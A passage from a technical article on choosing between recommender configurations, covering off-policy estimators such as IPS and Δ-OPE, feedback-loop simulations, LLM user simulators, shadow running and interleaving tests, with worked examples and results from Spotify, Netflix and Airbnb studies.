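| 0.2 | 200 | 5 | 2.2 points |
| 0.02 | 20 | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 0.002 | 2 | 500 | 22.4 points |

In the last row a single click makes the estimate 50%, and no clicks makes it 0%.

Clipping reduces the noise by setting a maximum weight, but it introduces bias. With a maximum of 2, the estimate for Y falls to 20 × 2 / 1,000, or 4%, while X stays at 5%, so X is wrongly ranked above Y. Dividing by the sum of the clipped weights instead of by $n$ fixes this case, because the estimate for Y becomes 40/400, or 10% again. It doesn't fix the sports-fan example, where a maximum of 2.5 gives every display of Y the same weight and the estimate returns to replay's 14.1%.

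Spotify tried these variants on 12 playlist recommenders that it had also tested live in the summer of 2018. The recommenders differed in features, training data and hyperparameters. Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*, counted a recommendation as successful if the user streamed a track from the playlist for at least 30 seconds. Most estimates used 1.34 million records from production, where the system already made some random choices. The team also had 6,285 sessions in which users saw a completely random layout. The pair counts below are calculated from the published rank correlations.

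| Estimator | Kendall's rank correlation with A/B results | Pairs in the right order, of 66 | Offline rank of the best live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS, weights up to 1,000,000 | 0.424 | 47 | 4th |
| IPS, weights up to 100 | 0.333 | 44 | 7th |
| Normalised IPS, weights up to 100,000 | 0.636 | 54 | 2nd |
| IPS on random layouts only | 0.394 | 46 | 6th |

Only the normalised version had a correlation clearly better than chance, and it put the two best live systems in the top two places. The version with weights up to 100 was the most misleading, because it ranked the fourth-worst live system first and nearly all the differences it found were statistically significant. Clipping the weights this tightly had removed the noise but left a bias that standard errors don't measure.

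The normalised estimator ordered 54 of the 66 pairs correctly, but its results are less encouraging for tied configurations. It correctly ordered six of the 11 pairs of systems adjacent in the live ranking, about what guessing would achieve, and 48 of the other 55. The best live system beat the baseline by 56%, so many of the pairs were easy to order. Gruson and colleagues also judged the clipping limits against the same A/B results they wanted to predict, and a limit chosen in advance might do worse.

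### When the log is not random

The video service Showmax, a client of Recombee, the company behind the comparison of five configurations on five services, had no random log. In *Comparing Offline and Online Evaluation Results of Recommender Systems*, Rehorek, Biza and colleagues (2018) tested three nearest-neighbour models live in Showmax's "watch next" slot. They also estimated the models' click-through rates from the production system's log. One model used similarities between users. The other two used similarities between items, one based on ratings and the other on descriptions.

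| Model | Live click-through | Log entries matched in replay | Replay estimate | Jaccard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items, by ratings | 3.84% | 9,536 | 3.69% | 0.022 |
| Items, by descriptions | 5.46% | 12,937 | 5.16% | 0.022 |
| Users | 6.21% | 109,027 | 1.26% | 0.029 |

Replay ranked the best live model last. The team's version of replay assumes that the logged system was equally likely to show every item, but the production system's choices were far from uniform and nearly the same as the user-based model's. Rehorek and colleagues attribute the failure to selection. Replay credits an item-based model only where its choice matches that of a very different algorithm, and an item that both algorithms choose is probably a good one. The user-based model also matches production on ordinary recommendations, so it gets no such advantage.

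This explains how replay can favour unusual models, but it doesn't fit the numbers well. The item-based estimates were slightly below the live rates. A model that nearly copies production should also score close to production's live rate of 6.06% (10,234 clicks on 168,848 recommendations). The entries that the user-based model matched had only 1,372 clicks. If the replay log had totals similar to production's in the live test, the entries that the model failed to match would need a click-through rate of about 15%. Another possible cause is a fault in the offline reconstruction, which had to reproduce the client's filtering rules and the data available at the time of each request.

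Their replacement metric, the Jaccard index estimator, uses the log entries where the model would have shown the same first item as production (matched) and those where the user clicked:

$$\mathrm{JIE}=\frac{|\text{clicked}\cap\text{matched}|}{|\text{clicked}\cup\text{matched}|}$$

The metric ranked the user-based model first but scored the other two models equally, although one had 42% higher live click-through than the other. It missed this difference because its denominator includes every click on an item that production showed but the model would not have shown. Users might also have clicked the item the model would have shown instead, but the metric counts these cases as failures.

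Suppose a log has 60 clicks. Model A matches 150 entries, five of them clicked, and scores 5/(150 + 60 − 5), or 0.024. Model B matches 66 entries, three of them clicked, and scores 3/(66 + 60 − 3), which is also 0.024. Users clicked on 4.5% of B's matches and only 3.3% of A's, but B loses this advantage because it matches production less often. A model that always recommended different, better items than production would score zero. Rehorek and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards the existing system, which they accepted to avoid showing people random films. If two configurations are tied, the metric would tend to favour the one whose recommendations differ less from production's.

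### Whole lists, and DCG as an estimate of live reward

A page usually has many slots, and the log may not contain the exact page that a new model would show. Suppose the logging system fills ten slots independently, with a 50% chance of choosing the new model's item in each. The whole list then matches once in 1,024 visits on average, and each match has a weight of 1,024. A catalogue of 100 items has $2.4\times10^{23}$ possible sets of 25, even ignoring order.

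The usual way out is to score each item separately, which requires assumptions about how people use a list. Jeunen and colleagues show that DCG, without the normalisation, is an unbiased estimate of live reward under five assumptions:

- What users see in one session doesn't affect their responses in another.
- The chance that someone looks at an item depends only on its position.
- The response to an item doesn't depend on the other items in the list.
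- A click requires that the person looked at the item, and its probability is the chance of looking times the item's quality for that person.
- The old model could have shown any item that the new one would show.

Each click has a weight equal to the chance that people look at the item's new position divided by the chance that they looked at its old one. If 40% of people look at the fifth position and everyone looks at the first, a click on an item that moves from fifth to first counts as 2.5 clicks.

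Ordinary DCG leaves out the division and uses the logarithmic discount whether or not it matches where people look. It is therefore usually biased even if all five assumptions hold, and they rarely hold exactly. For example, the Booking.com model that filled the page with near-identical hotels violated the third assumption.

Normalising can also reverse the order of two models. Jeunen and colleagues give an example with two users, two items and one slot. Item 1 has a reward of 1 for both users, while item 2 has a reward of 0 for the first user and 2.5 for the second.

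| | Reward from user 1 | Reward from user 2 | Mean DCG | Mean NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always show item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Always show item 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The second model earns more, but the first has the higher NDCG. (The paper prints NDCG values of 0.64 and 0.36, because it divides the second user's reward by 3.5, the sum for both items. Dividing by 2.5, the best that one slot can earn, gives the values above and the same reversal.)

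Normalising DCG gives every user equal weight, however much gain is available from each, so it can also create ties. Suppose one shopper wants one unit of a product and another wants ten units of a different product, and gain is the number of units wanted. Model M ranks the right product first for the small buyer and misses the large buyer's product, and model N does the reverse. Both have a mean NDCG of 0.5, but their mean DCGs are 0.5 and 5. Computing DCG alongside NDCG takes almost no extra work and would separate the models. But NDCG may be the better guide for a service that wants to please as many people as possible, because a few heavy users can dominate DCG.

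Jeunen and colleagues compared both metrics with live results on a short-video platform, using a week of data from more than 40 million users. They computed the offline score and the average number of positive responses per session for each day, then correlated the two series. For the old ranker on the main feed, with explicit responses such as likes, the correlation was 0.98 using the corrected DCG and −0.91 using NDCG. Across all eight combinations of feed, response type and ranker, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.98 for the corrected DCG and from −0.93 to −0.32 for NDCG.

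The negative correlations are weaker evidence against NDCG than they appear. Each one tracks a single ranker's daily scores over only five or six days, judging by the reported p-values. On days with long sessions, people leave more likes in total, so DCG rises, but longer lists are harder to order perfectly, so NDCG falls. This day-to-day variation has little to do with choosing between two rankers.

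They tested that choice separately, with a new system that had clearly beaten the old one live. Both DCG and NDCG favoured the new system in all 20 combinations of five days and four response types. DCG reached statistical significance more often than NDCG over a wide range of clipping limits, but lost this advantage without clipping. Since all 20 cases compare the same two systems and the improvement was large, the test doesn't show how well either metric would compare systems with similar live performance.

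### Estimating the difference directly

A team choosing between configurations A and B needs to know the difference between them more than the value of either one. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, estimate it in one step:

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_A(a_i\mid x_i)-\pi_B(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

The result equals A's IPS estimate minus B's on the same log, but its standard error is smaller than if the two estimates were treated as independent. Where A and B would show the same item, the weight is zero, so random variation in those responses cancels out instead of being counted twice.

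Suppose a logging system picks one of two candidate items at random on each visit, users click 10% of the time, and A and B agree on 90% of visits. With 100,000 visits:

| Estimate | Variance per visit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.19 | 0.14 points |
| A minus B, treated as independent | 0.38 | 0.19 points |
| A minus B, estimated directly | 0.04 | 0.06 points |

The direct estimate requires 160,000 visits for a difference of 0.1 percentage points, such as 10.0% against 10.1%, to reach two standard errors. The independent version requires about 1.5 million. At 10,000 randomised visits a day, that is 16 days compared with about five months. With ten equally likely candidates instead of two, the direct estimate would require 800,000 visits because the weights are larger.

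Subtracting a constant from every reward can reduce the variance further without adding bias. Jeunen and Ustimenko derive the best constant, which is the average reward weighted towards cases where A and B disagree. Subtracting it makes little difference when 10% of people click, but cuts the variance roughly tenfold when 90% of people finish a video.

In one simulation, estimating the difference between two systems directly revealed a small true difference that estimating each system separately never did. This was partly because the separate estimates had to meet a strict rule, which counted a difference only if their confidence intervals did not overlap. Two intervals can overlap even when a paired test finds a clear difference, as happened with two of the Spotify systems.

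Konishi measured how much a shared log helps, on a video dataset where the true response to every video is known. For two fairly similar models, IPS on a shared log gave the wrong winner in 9.05% of 10,000 trials. Comparing the averages of two separate A/B groups gave the wrong winner in 27.49%, even though each group's average was less noisy than the IPS estimate for the same model. The advantage of the shared log disappeared as the models became less alike and the IPS weights grew.

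Configurations with equal NDCG may not be alike in this sense. On the New York check-in data, one recommender trained with two different seeds produced lists of 20 places that had only about three in common, and a direct estimate would save little for such a pair. List overlap in a behavioural test is therefore an early indication of whether this method is worth trying.

The same idea can improve an A/B test, where the random choices come from assigning users to groups. In *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, Jeunen (2026) treats both groups as one log and gives no weight to responses where the two models would have shown the same thing. He proves that the variance is never higher than that of the ordinary comparison. The method works even for models that always return the same list for the same request, as most production rankers do. The evidence so far comes from simulations,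 and Jeunen warns against using them to predict the gain on a real site.

Two things limit the saving. First, two top-ten lists that share nine items still count as different lists, so the method has to score items separately, which again relies on the assumptions about browsing. Second, in Jeunen's simulation of lists, the simplest version of the method became noisier than an ordinary A/B test when the rankers differed a lot. Only subtracting a constant for each position prevented this.

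Users also return, so Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2025), in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, let a user's response depend on everything the user has seen before. If A and B agree on 90% of requests, independently each time, they agree on all of a user's first 20 requests only 12% of the time. By the twentieth request, most users have had different experiences under A and B, and their responses no longer cancel. Sakhi and colleagues conclude that estimates from logs can't generally replace A/B tests, and instead use such estimates to analyse the tests.

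### Recent evidence from Netflix and Airbnb

Netflix uses IPS as its main offline metric for choosing which picture represents a title. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, describe a small share of traffic in which a random system picks the picture and records the exact probability of each choice. In their experience, these exact probabilities matter more than anything else for making offline results track live ones. They compared three new models with the existing one on five picture formats, then ran each in an A/B test for at least four weeks. The columns for the formats give the change in the IPS estimate:

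| New model | Short panel | Landscape panel | Horizontal panel | Billboard | Vertical box | Live discovery metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds image content | +1.07% | +0.42% | −0.03% | −0.32% | −0.13% | No clear change |
| One model for all formats | +2.24% | +1.65% | +0.25% | −0.02% | −0.30% | No clear change |
| Both changes | +5.69% | +1.67% | +1.09% | +0.04% | −0.09% | +0.127% |

The model with the best IPS results was also the only clear winner live. The second model gained more than 1% offline on two formats, which the team considers a large effect, but it had no clear live gain. The live metric covers all formats together, so gains on less common ones may hardly affect it. These results are encouraging but limited evidence that IPS predicts live performance, because they cover only three models and the IPS figures have no error margins.

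Netflix also tested estimates of how much engagement it would lose by removing each homepage row. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Raw Engagement*) compared normalised IPS estimates with 11 A/B tests that removed rows, and report an $R^2$ of 0.82. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.91, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.98 for 11 tests. To reduce noise, they limited the probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 and required at least 100 observations per row. They propose comparing two models by the difference between the models' estimates, but the A/B tests checked only the value of rows, so the $R^2$ doesn't show how well that comparison works.

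Airbnb decided against IPS for search because, according to Zhang and colleagues, the estimates tend to be very noisy and the search system's complexity makes it hard to calculate the probability that a given listing appears. The contrast with Netflix and Spotify fits the mathematics of IPS, since Netflix chose from a limited set of pictures for each title and Spotify from about 200 playlists, whereas an Airbnb search page is an ordered list from a large inventory.

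A team can check whether its log is good enough before trusting an estimate. The weights should average about 1. If 30% of a new configuration's recommendations had no chance of appearing in the log, the weights will average about 0.7. The effective number of records, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, measures how much data remains after weighting. In the first example, it is 200 out of 1,000 for the model that always shows Y. The team can also apply the estimator to pairs of models from past A/B tests, choosing the clipping limit on some of the tests and checking it on the rest.

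## Simulating what happens after release

Log-based estimates and behavioural tests measure a model at one moment. After release, the model determines what users see, and users' responses become training data for the next version. Two configurations that tie on today's log will produce different logs once each serves its own users, and retraining can widen the difference. A live test of a week or two may end before much of this happens, so researchers study the feedback loop with simulated users.

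### The loop, and two products by hand

Most simulators follow the same steps:

1. Give each artificial user hidden preferences and a rule for choosing from what they see.
2. Train the model on a starting log.
3. Recommend a list to each active user.
4. Let the users choose, and add their choices to the log.
5. Retrain the model on the new log and return to step 3.

The model sees only the log, but the researcher knows the hidden preferences and can measure how much users like every item they get.

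Suppose a shop has one slot and two products, X and Y, which users like equally. X happens to have 55% of the clicks in the log. Configuration P shows each product in proportion to its clicks. Configuration Q leans slightly towards the popular one. If $c_X$ and $c_Y$ are the click counts, Q shows X with probability

$$s=\frac{c_X^{1.3}}{c_X^{1.3}+c_Y^{1.3}}$$

This gives 56.5% in the first round. With one slot, held-out NDCG is the chance that the model shows the product the user clicked, which is 0.505 for P and 0.506 for Q. The table gives X's expected share of displays under different assumptions. In the column for all clicks, each round adds as many clicks as the starting log contained. In the last column, half of each round's clicks come from people who find a product on their own and choose X and Y equally often.

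| Round | P, retrained on the latest round | Q, retrained on the latest round | Q, retrained on all clicks so far | Q, latest round, half the clicks independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 5 | 55.0% | 67.8% | 59.3% | 51.2% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 94.1% | 61.2% | 50.1% |

If Q is retrained on only the latest round of clicks, it ends up showing almost nothing but X, even though nobody prefers X. Keeping old clicks in the training data slows this drift, and enough clicks from outside the recommendations reverse it. When the split is nearly even, Q's lean toward X grows only if more than about 77% (1/1.3) of clicks come from recommendations.

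The team would not detect the problem from held-out NDCG. If they retrained Q on its clicks from round 10, it would score about 0.92 on held-out clicks from that round, because it would be predicting choices that its own rankings had caused.

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) found that feedback loops increased popularity bias with several algorithms. The effects were generally stronger for users in the minority group.

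### Offline scores and simulated ratings

In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. The recommenders included nearest-neighbour models, matrix factorisation and neural networks. There was also a random baseline and an "oracle" that knew the users' true preferences.

In two environments, every item belongs to a topic and each user likes some topics more than others. These preferences stay fixed in the static environment. In the dynamic one, consuming an item makes the user like its topic more and the other topics slightly less, but too much of one topic in a short time bores the user and lowers the rating. Two more environments represent users and items as vectors, which in one of them are fitted to real film ratings. In the last two, users choose from a list while knowing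 only part of what each item is worth to them.

The four larger environments had about 1,000 users and 1,700 items. Krauth and colleagues drew 100,000 ratings at random, tuned each recommender for the lowest rating error, and computed its NDCG@20. They then recommended one item to each of 200 users in the dynamic topic environment, added the resulting ratings to the data, retrained the recommender, and repeated this until they had 200,000 ratings. They averaged the results of ten runs.

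NDCG predicted the average rating of recommended items in all six environments, but beyond a certain point, further gains in NDCG raised ratings very little. Several models also did better or worse than their offline scores suggested:

- **Popular items and random items.** Recommending the items with the highest average rating had almost the same NDCG as recommending at random. The two also performed alike in the static topic environment. In the dynamic one, the popular items earned much higher ratings, because repeated exposure had made users like their topics. Average liking for each topic started near 3 out of 5 and ended above 4.5 for two of them.
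- **CF-NADE and LLORMA.** These two models had similar NDCG, but CF-NADE improved much more slowly in the dynamic environment. It did significantly better when preferences stayed fixed.
- **AutoRec.** This neural network barely beat random choice in the first round. Once it had data from its own recommendations, it soon matched the best models. A live test that stopped early would have rejected it.

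LLORMA's offline score was misleading for a simpler reason. Cross-validation trained it on 80,000 ratings, while the simulation started with all 100,000, and the extra data raised its NDCG to 0.948. The amount of data also changed how other models ranked. In a single run starting from only 1,000 ratings, a Bayesian version of matrix factorisation finished behind a plainer version, although it was among the best with 100,000.

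The overall agreement probably makes offline testing look more reliable than it is. Krauth and colleagues drew the offline ratings uniformly, so the test data had none of the exposure bias of a real log. The models also ranged from random choice to perfect knowledge, which makes a high correlation easier to get. They compared algorithms, each with one tuned configuration, so the result is little evidence about configurations of one algorithm that have equal offline scores.

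They argue that failure in simulation is strong evidence against a recommender. That claim seems too strong when the simulator's design causes the failure. In the static topic environment, for example, popularity carries no information because the simulator draws every user's tastes independently, but on a real site many people may want the same bestseller.

### Whether corrections for popularity bias last

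A configuration that promotes lesser-known items could lose its effect as the model is retrained. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, tested this with eight algorithms and a popularity baseline on four datasets. Two of them differ greatly in density. MovieLens-1M had 5,949 users and 2,810 films after filtering, with 96 ratings per user, while the product-review site Epinions had 8,485 users and 8,462 items, with 35 per user.

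At each of about 50 steps, the simulator retrained every model and gave each user 30 recommendations. The user picked one at random and rated it, usually close to 4 out of 5. Holzleitner and colleagues ran the whole simulation five times.

They applied two re-ranking methods, xQuAD and calibration. xQuAD promotes items outside the "short head", the smallest group of bestsellers that accounts for 80% of interactions. Calibration, like Calibrated Popularity, matches the popularity mix of the list to that of the user's history. A weight from 0.2 to 0.8 controls the strength of each method.

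On MovieLens-1M, xQuAD and Calibration both kept the average popularity of recommendations lower throughout the simulation, but they needed weights of 0.6 or 0.8 for a notable effect. On Epinions, even high weights sometimes did little. xQuAD was often better than Calibration at getting rare items into the lists.

Average popularity rises in any such simulation because the log keeps growing. On Epinions, each step adds 8,485 ratings, which would be about one per item if spread evenly over the 8,462 items, or 50 per item over the simulation. On MovieLens-1M, an even spread would add about two per item at each step. Without re-ranking, the popularity of recommended items rose much faster than this, especially with BPR-MF on Epinions.

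On Epinions, the graph-based model RP3β first recommended many rare items, then moved towards popular ones after a few steps. The linear models EASE and SLIM were accurate but could recommend less and less of the catalogue over time.

The lasting effect of re-ranking may depend on how the simulated users choose. They accept any of the 30 items with equal probability, so an obscure item promoted into the list is chosen as often as a bestseller. If real users skipped the obscure items, those items would gain little new data and the correction might fade. The charts for the re-ranked models cover popularity and fairness but not NDCG, so they don't show how much the high weights reduce accuracy.

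Jannach and colleagues' 2015 study, which also included a simulation, has the result closest to a tie between models. According to Holzleitner and colleagues, the study found that algorithms with quite similar accuracy could develop very different patterns of bias.

### Changing the simulated users

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, used Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories to simulate two years with monthly retraining, varying the share of choices that come from recommendations. On the Amazon data, increasing that share from 0% to 100% raised the Gini coefficient of purchases from 0.71 to 0.95 under one model, SpectralCF. The effect was much milder on Last.fm.

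Purchases became concentrated fastest under SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR-MF. These models also had the lowest coverage before the simulation began, at 1.7%, 4.1% and 7.5% of items. The other five models covered at least 39%. BPR-MF and a graph-based model, NGCF, had fairly close NDCG@10 scores of 0.250 and 0.230, but NGCF covered five times as many items. In this case, a coverage test before the simulation would have identified the three models under which purchases became concentrated fastest.

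Barlacchi and colleagues also report that individual users' consumption became less diverse over time, and attribute this to the feedback loop. But they report the decline for all the shares they tried, apparently including 0%, where nobody follows a recommendation. If so, at least part of the decline comes from the rule for independent choices, which draws 40% of a user's options from their own past purchases.

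Simple, extreme users can expose such dependence. Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, sent several kinds of artificial user through a large production recommender:

- "Lazy" users always took the top item, and "uniform" users picked at random from ten.
- Other users favoured popular items or avoided them, to varying degrees.

Each user started from one random item, on average at the 50th percentile of popularity. For uniform users, the next recommendations rose to about the 83rd percentile and were still there after 50 steps. Lazy users ended at the 80th percentile, so this part of the choice rule made little difference. Users with a strong preference for popular items soon got the most popular ones, while those who avoided them got items of middling popularity. These results show that a bias towards popular items need not keep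 growing, but Yao and colleagues did not retrain the model during a run, so they tested only how it reacts to one person's growing history.

Small choices in a simulation's code can affect its results as much as the simulated users do. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce a 2018 simulation of whether recommenders make people's behaviour more alike. The original paired each user with the most similar person according to the model. The reproduction at first paired users by their true preferences, a difference of one line of code among hundreds. Matrix factorisation made users more alike than an ideal recommender would under the original pairing, but less alike under the other.

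Such simulations have been compared to Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation, which shows that one simple preference about neighbours is enough to divide a town. The model doesn't show how much of any real town's segregation comes from that preference. Similarly, the two-product example shows that a slight lean towards one product can lead to that product dominating the log, but the 94% figure depends on the numbers put into the simulation.

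### Simulators checked against real tests

Language models can now play the users, reading product pages and deciding what to click. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *UserArena*, checked eight such simulators against one A/B test of two ranking policies on a large Asian shopping platform. Each simulator sent 5,000 artificial users through each policy. If the real difference in click-through rate had been one percentage point, these would have been the predictions:

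| Simulator | Predicted difference, in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, without special training | 0.004 |
| AlignUSER | 0.020 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.162 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.191 |
| STA | 0.297 |
| OPTD | 0.713 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2.154 |

OPTD, which Zhao and colleagues developed, came closest but still missed 29% of the effect. All eight favoured the policy that won live, but a single A/B test can't show whether they would usually pick the winner. The smallest predictions are also too close to zero to support a choice.

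In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence for one of these methods. They simulated 55 past A/B tests on a food platform and compared the predicted number of pages visited with the real number. The rank correlation was positive and higher than for the other simulators they tried. This doesn't contradict the poor result in UserArena, because a simulator that shrinks every effect to a fiftieth of its true size can still rank strategies correctly.

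### Running tied configurations through a simulator

The predicted size of an effect is unreliable, so a team should look at which configuration performs best and whether that changes with the assumptions. In the two-product shop, suppose 5% of people who see X click on it and 6% of people who see Y click on it. The old system favoured X, so X has 70% of the logged clicks. P and Q would get click rates of 5.30% and 5.25% in the first round, a difference that a short live test could easily miss. These are the rates in round ten, with retraining on the latest round. Independent users choose Y over X by six to five.

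| Share of clicks from recommendations | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.69% | 5.02% |
| 50% | 5.59% | 5.65% |

When all clicks come from recommendations, Q locks in the weaker product, while P gradually corrects the old system's bias. When half the clicks are independent, both models correct the bias, and Q's lean then favours the better product. Q starts with the higher held-out NDCG, 0.600 against 0.580, so a team tuning on that score would choose Q in both cases.

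To simulate real configurations, the team can start from its own log and retrain as often as the site does. It should vary how often users follow recommendations, how much they favour the top positions, and whether they seek or avoid popular items. It needs to run each configuration with several random seeds, and should choose the measure of success before the first run.

If one configuration wins under every plausible set of simulated users, the team has a modest reason to prefer it. If the winner changes when an assumption about users changes, the team knows which assumption to check. It can estimate some values from its logs, such as the share of clicks that come through recommendations. Users' responses to items they have never seen are harder to estimate and require a live test.

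## Live tests on a small share of users

A team can test a new model live while limiting how many users see its results by raising the exposure in stages. The first stage is shadow running, in which the new model scores real requests while users still see the old model's results. Interleaving then shows a small group results from both models on one page. Finally, a limited A/B test shows another small group results from the new model alone.

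### Shadow running

Shadow running can reveal faults that an offline test misses, because the model has to work inside the live system. *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023) recommends it for checking whether a model delays page loads and what effect the delay has. The team can also collect the pages the new model would produce from current stock and prices, and run behavioural tests on them.

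A shadow run doesn't solve the missing-label problem, because users still respond only to the production system's results. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) describes a week-long shadow run on a million users, in which a large recommender's mean reciprocal rank was 7% to 23% above a small one's on three tasks. But two configurations that tie on old logs may well tie again in a shadow run.

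In *PEAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a second model fills the gap by predicting orders from each complete list. AI agents propose new settings for an e-commerce search engine, and a candidate moves up a stage only if the confidence interval for its effect lies entirely above zero. A person must approve each change before any user sees it. Two candidates for one task went through every stage:

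| Candidate | Shadow running, predicted orders | Short live test, orders | Long live test, orders per daily active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +45.9% | +15.5% | +2.7% |
| B | +61.6% | +29.8% | +2.2% |

The gains shrank at each stage, and the ranking of the two candidates reversed. The stages used different measures and periods, which explains part of the drop, but selection probably contributed too. Across three tasks, the team ran 454 experimental groups in shadow and promoted 13 candidates. At the common 5% significance level, about 11 would have passed by chance even if no candidate had any effect. The long live tests confirmed significant gains on two tasks, so the shadow stage found some good candidates. Still, passing it is weak evidence that any one candidate is good.

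### Team-draft interleaving

In team-draft interleaving, two rankers take turns picking items. In an example from Airbnb's 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, the current ranker C returns the listings a, b, c, d, e, and the new ranker T returns b, c, a, f, g. A coin toss puts C first, and in each round each ranker selects its highest listing that is not yet on the page.

| Round | C's pick | T's pick | Added to the page |
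|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | a for C, then b for T |
| 2 | c | c | c for neither |
| 3 | d | f | d for C, then f for T |

The guest sees a, b, c, d, f. If T had won the toss, the order would have been b, a, c, f, d. Each ranker goes first in half of all searches, so a guest who clicked at random would favour neither.

A click or booking counts as a win for the ranker that picked the item. Airbnb adds up the wins for each guest and then counts guests:

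$$\tau=\frac{n_T-n_C}{N}$$

Here $n_T$ is the number of guests with more wins for T, $n_C$ is the number with more wins for C, and $N$ is the total number of guests in the test.

Bookings are harder to credit than clicks because guests search several times before they book. *Beyond A/B Test* (Zhang, Du and colleagues) describes a guest who clicks the same listing three times, twice when it belongs to team A and once when it belongs to team B. B wins if the first click gets the credit, but A wins if the last click or all three get it. Airbnb tried several rules and chose the one that agreed best with A/B tests as its main metric.

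Both rankers picked listing c at the same point, so a booking of it gives no reason to prefer either and counts for neither. Older versions still assign such items to one of the rankers. *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) gives an example of a page of three documents where the third is the same in every possible draft and is assigned to each ranker half the time. A click on it gives a point to one of them at random, which only adds noise.

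Leaving out shared picks has a small drawback. If C orders four listings a, b, c, d and T orders them b, c, d, a, only bookings of a or b count in the comparison. T gets no credit for a booking of c, although it ranked c one place higher than C did. Airbnb considers a one-place shift too small to matter.

### Why interleaving needs fewer users

Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims compared the two kinds of test in 2008. According to the blog post *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008), they found that interleaving made it much easier to see which ranker people preferred, mainly because each searcher only had to express a relative preference.

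An A/B test compares two groups of different people, whose reasons for visiting may affect sales far more than the ranking does. DoorDash, a food-delivery company, gives hunger as an example. Interleaving merges both rankings into one page, so both are tested on the same person at the same level of hunger. The analysis can also exclude picks the rankers share and people who take no action. Over five DoorDash tests, interleaving was on average about 67 times as sensitive as an A/B test, and about 384 times as sensitive with these exclusions.

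Iizuka, Morita and Kato (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons*, give another reason why interleaving can be efficient. People often leave once they have found something good, so a good item from the better ranker takes clicks away from the worse one and widens the gap in clicks between them. In their model, interleaving has no advantage if what people look at doesn't depend on relevance. But the model leaves out differences between users, so interleaving could still help on a real site even then.

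An invented example shows how large the saving can be. Of 100,000 people in an interleaving test, 3,000 make a booking. For 2,200 of them, the booked item belongs to neither team. The other 800 split 440 to 360 in favour of T. The margin of 80 is 2.8 times its standard error, $\sqrt{800}$.

Now suppose each model runs alone, and half of the people who miss their preferred item book something else. T would get 2,820 bookings per 100,000 people and C 2,780. An A/B test would need about 2.7 million people per group to detect that difference reliably, or 54 times as many people in total.

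If everyone who missed their preferred item booked something else, both models would get 3,000 bookings, but the interleaving test would still show a clear win for T. DoorDash warns of this effect, which is a good reason not to treat an interleaving margin as a sales forecast.

### How well Airbnb's methods agree with A/B tests

Each interleaving test at Airbnb uses about 6% of the traffic of a regular A/B test and runs for a third of the time, which gives the company's figure of a 50-fold gain. Zhang and colleagues compared 29 interleaving tests with A/B tests of the same or nearly the same ranker. The direction matched in 82% of cases, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.6. With so few pairs, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 64% to 94% for the match rate and 0.30 to 0.79 for the correlation.

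Noise in the A/B tests makes the agreement look worse than it is. *Interleaved Online Testing in Large-Scale Systems* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined 75 such pairs at Amazon and found that the directions disagreed about as often as noise would predict. Two features of Airbnb's process could make the agreement look better than it is. Only promising rankers go on to an A/B test, so many pairs may agree simply because both results are positive. The company also chose its crediting rule partly for its agreement with A/B tests.

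The 2025 paper also describes a method that leaves pages intact. In this counterfactual evaluation, each guest sees one ranker's results, as in an A/B test, while the system also computes the other ranker's list. If a guest books a listing that the displayed ranker placed $m$ positions higher than the other would have, the displayed ranker gains

$$g=1-\gamma^{\max(m-2,\,0)}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a listing in second place that the other ranker put eighth has a gain of 0.34, and a difference of one or two places gives no gain. Guests mostly book listings near the top, so either ranker's total gain rises when guests see its results, and the test compares the totals of the two groups.

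This measure needed about a hundredth of an A/B test's traffic. Airbnb's main metric combines it with a more conservative one and needed about a fifteenth. Across 30 tests, the main metric had a correlation of 0.65 with A/B results. Bookings of listings that both rankers put in similar places had a correlation of −0.29. This is not clearly different from zero, which is consistent with the decision to ignore them. The method worked badly when one ranker made much better use of guests' recent activity, because that ranker could then benefit from clicks on the other ranker's results.

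### Effects that a merged page hides

Interleaving can mislead when a ranker is optimised for the page as a whole. Airbnb tested one that moved some listings to serve a second objective and was meant to keep bookings level. Bookings stayed level in the A/B test, but the ranker lost badly in the interleaving test because the current ranker's listings looked more attractive beside its own. A configuration that favours variety could lose an interleaving test for the same reason, so counterfactual evaluation would be the better choice for it.

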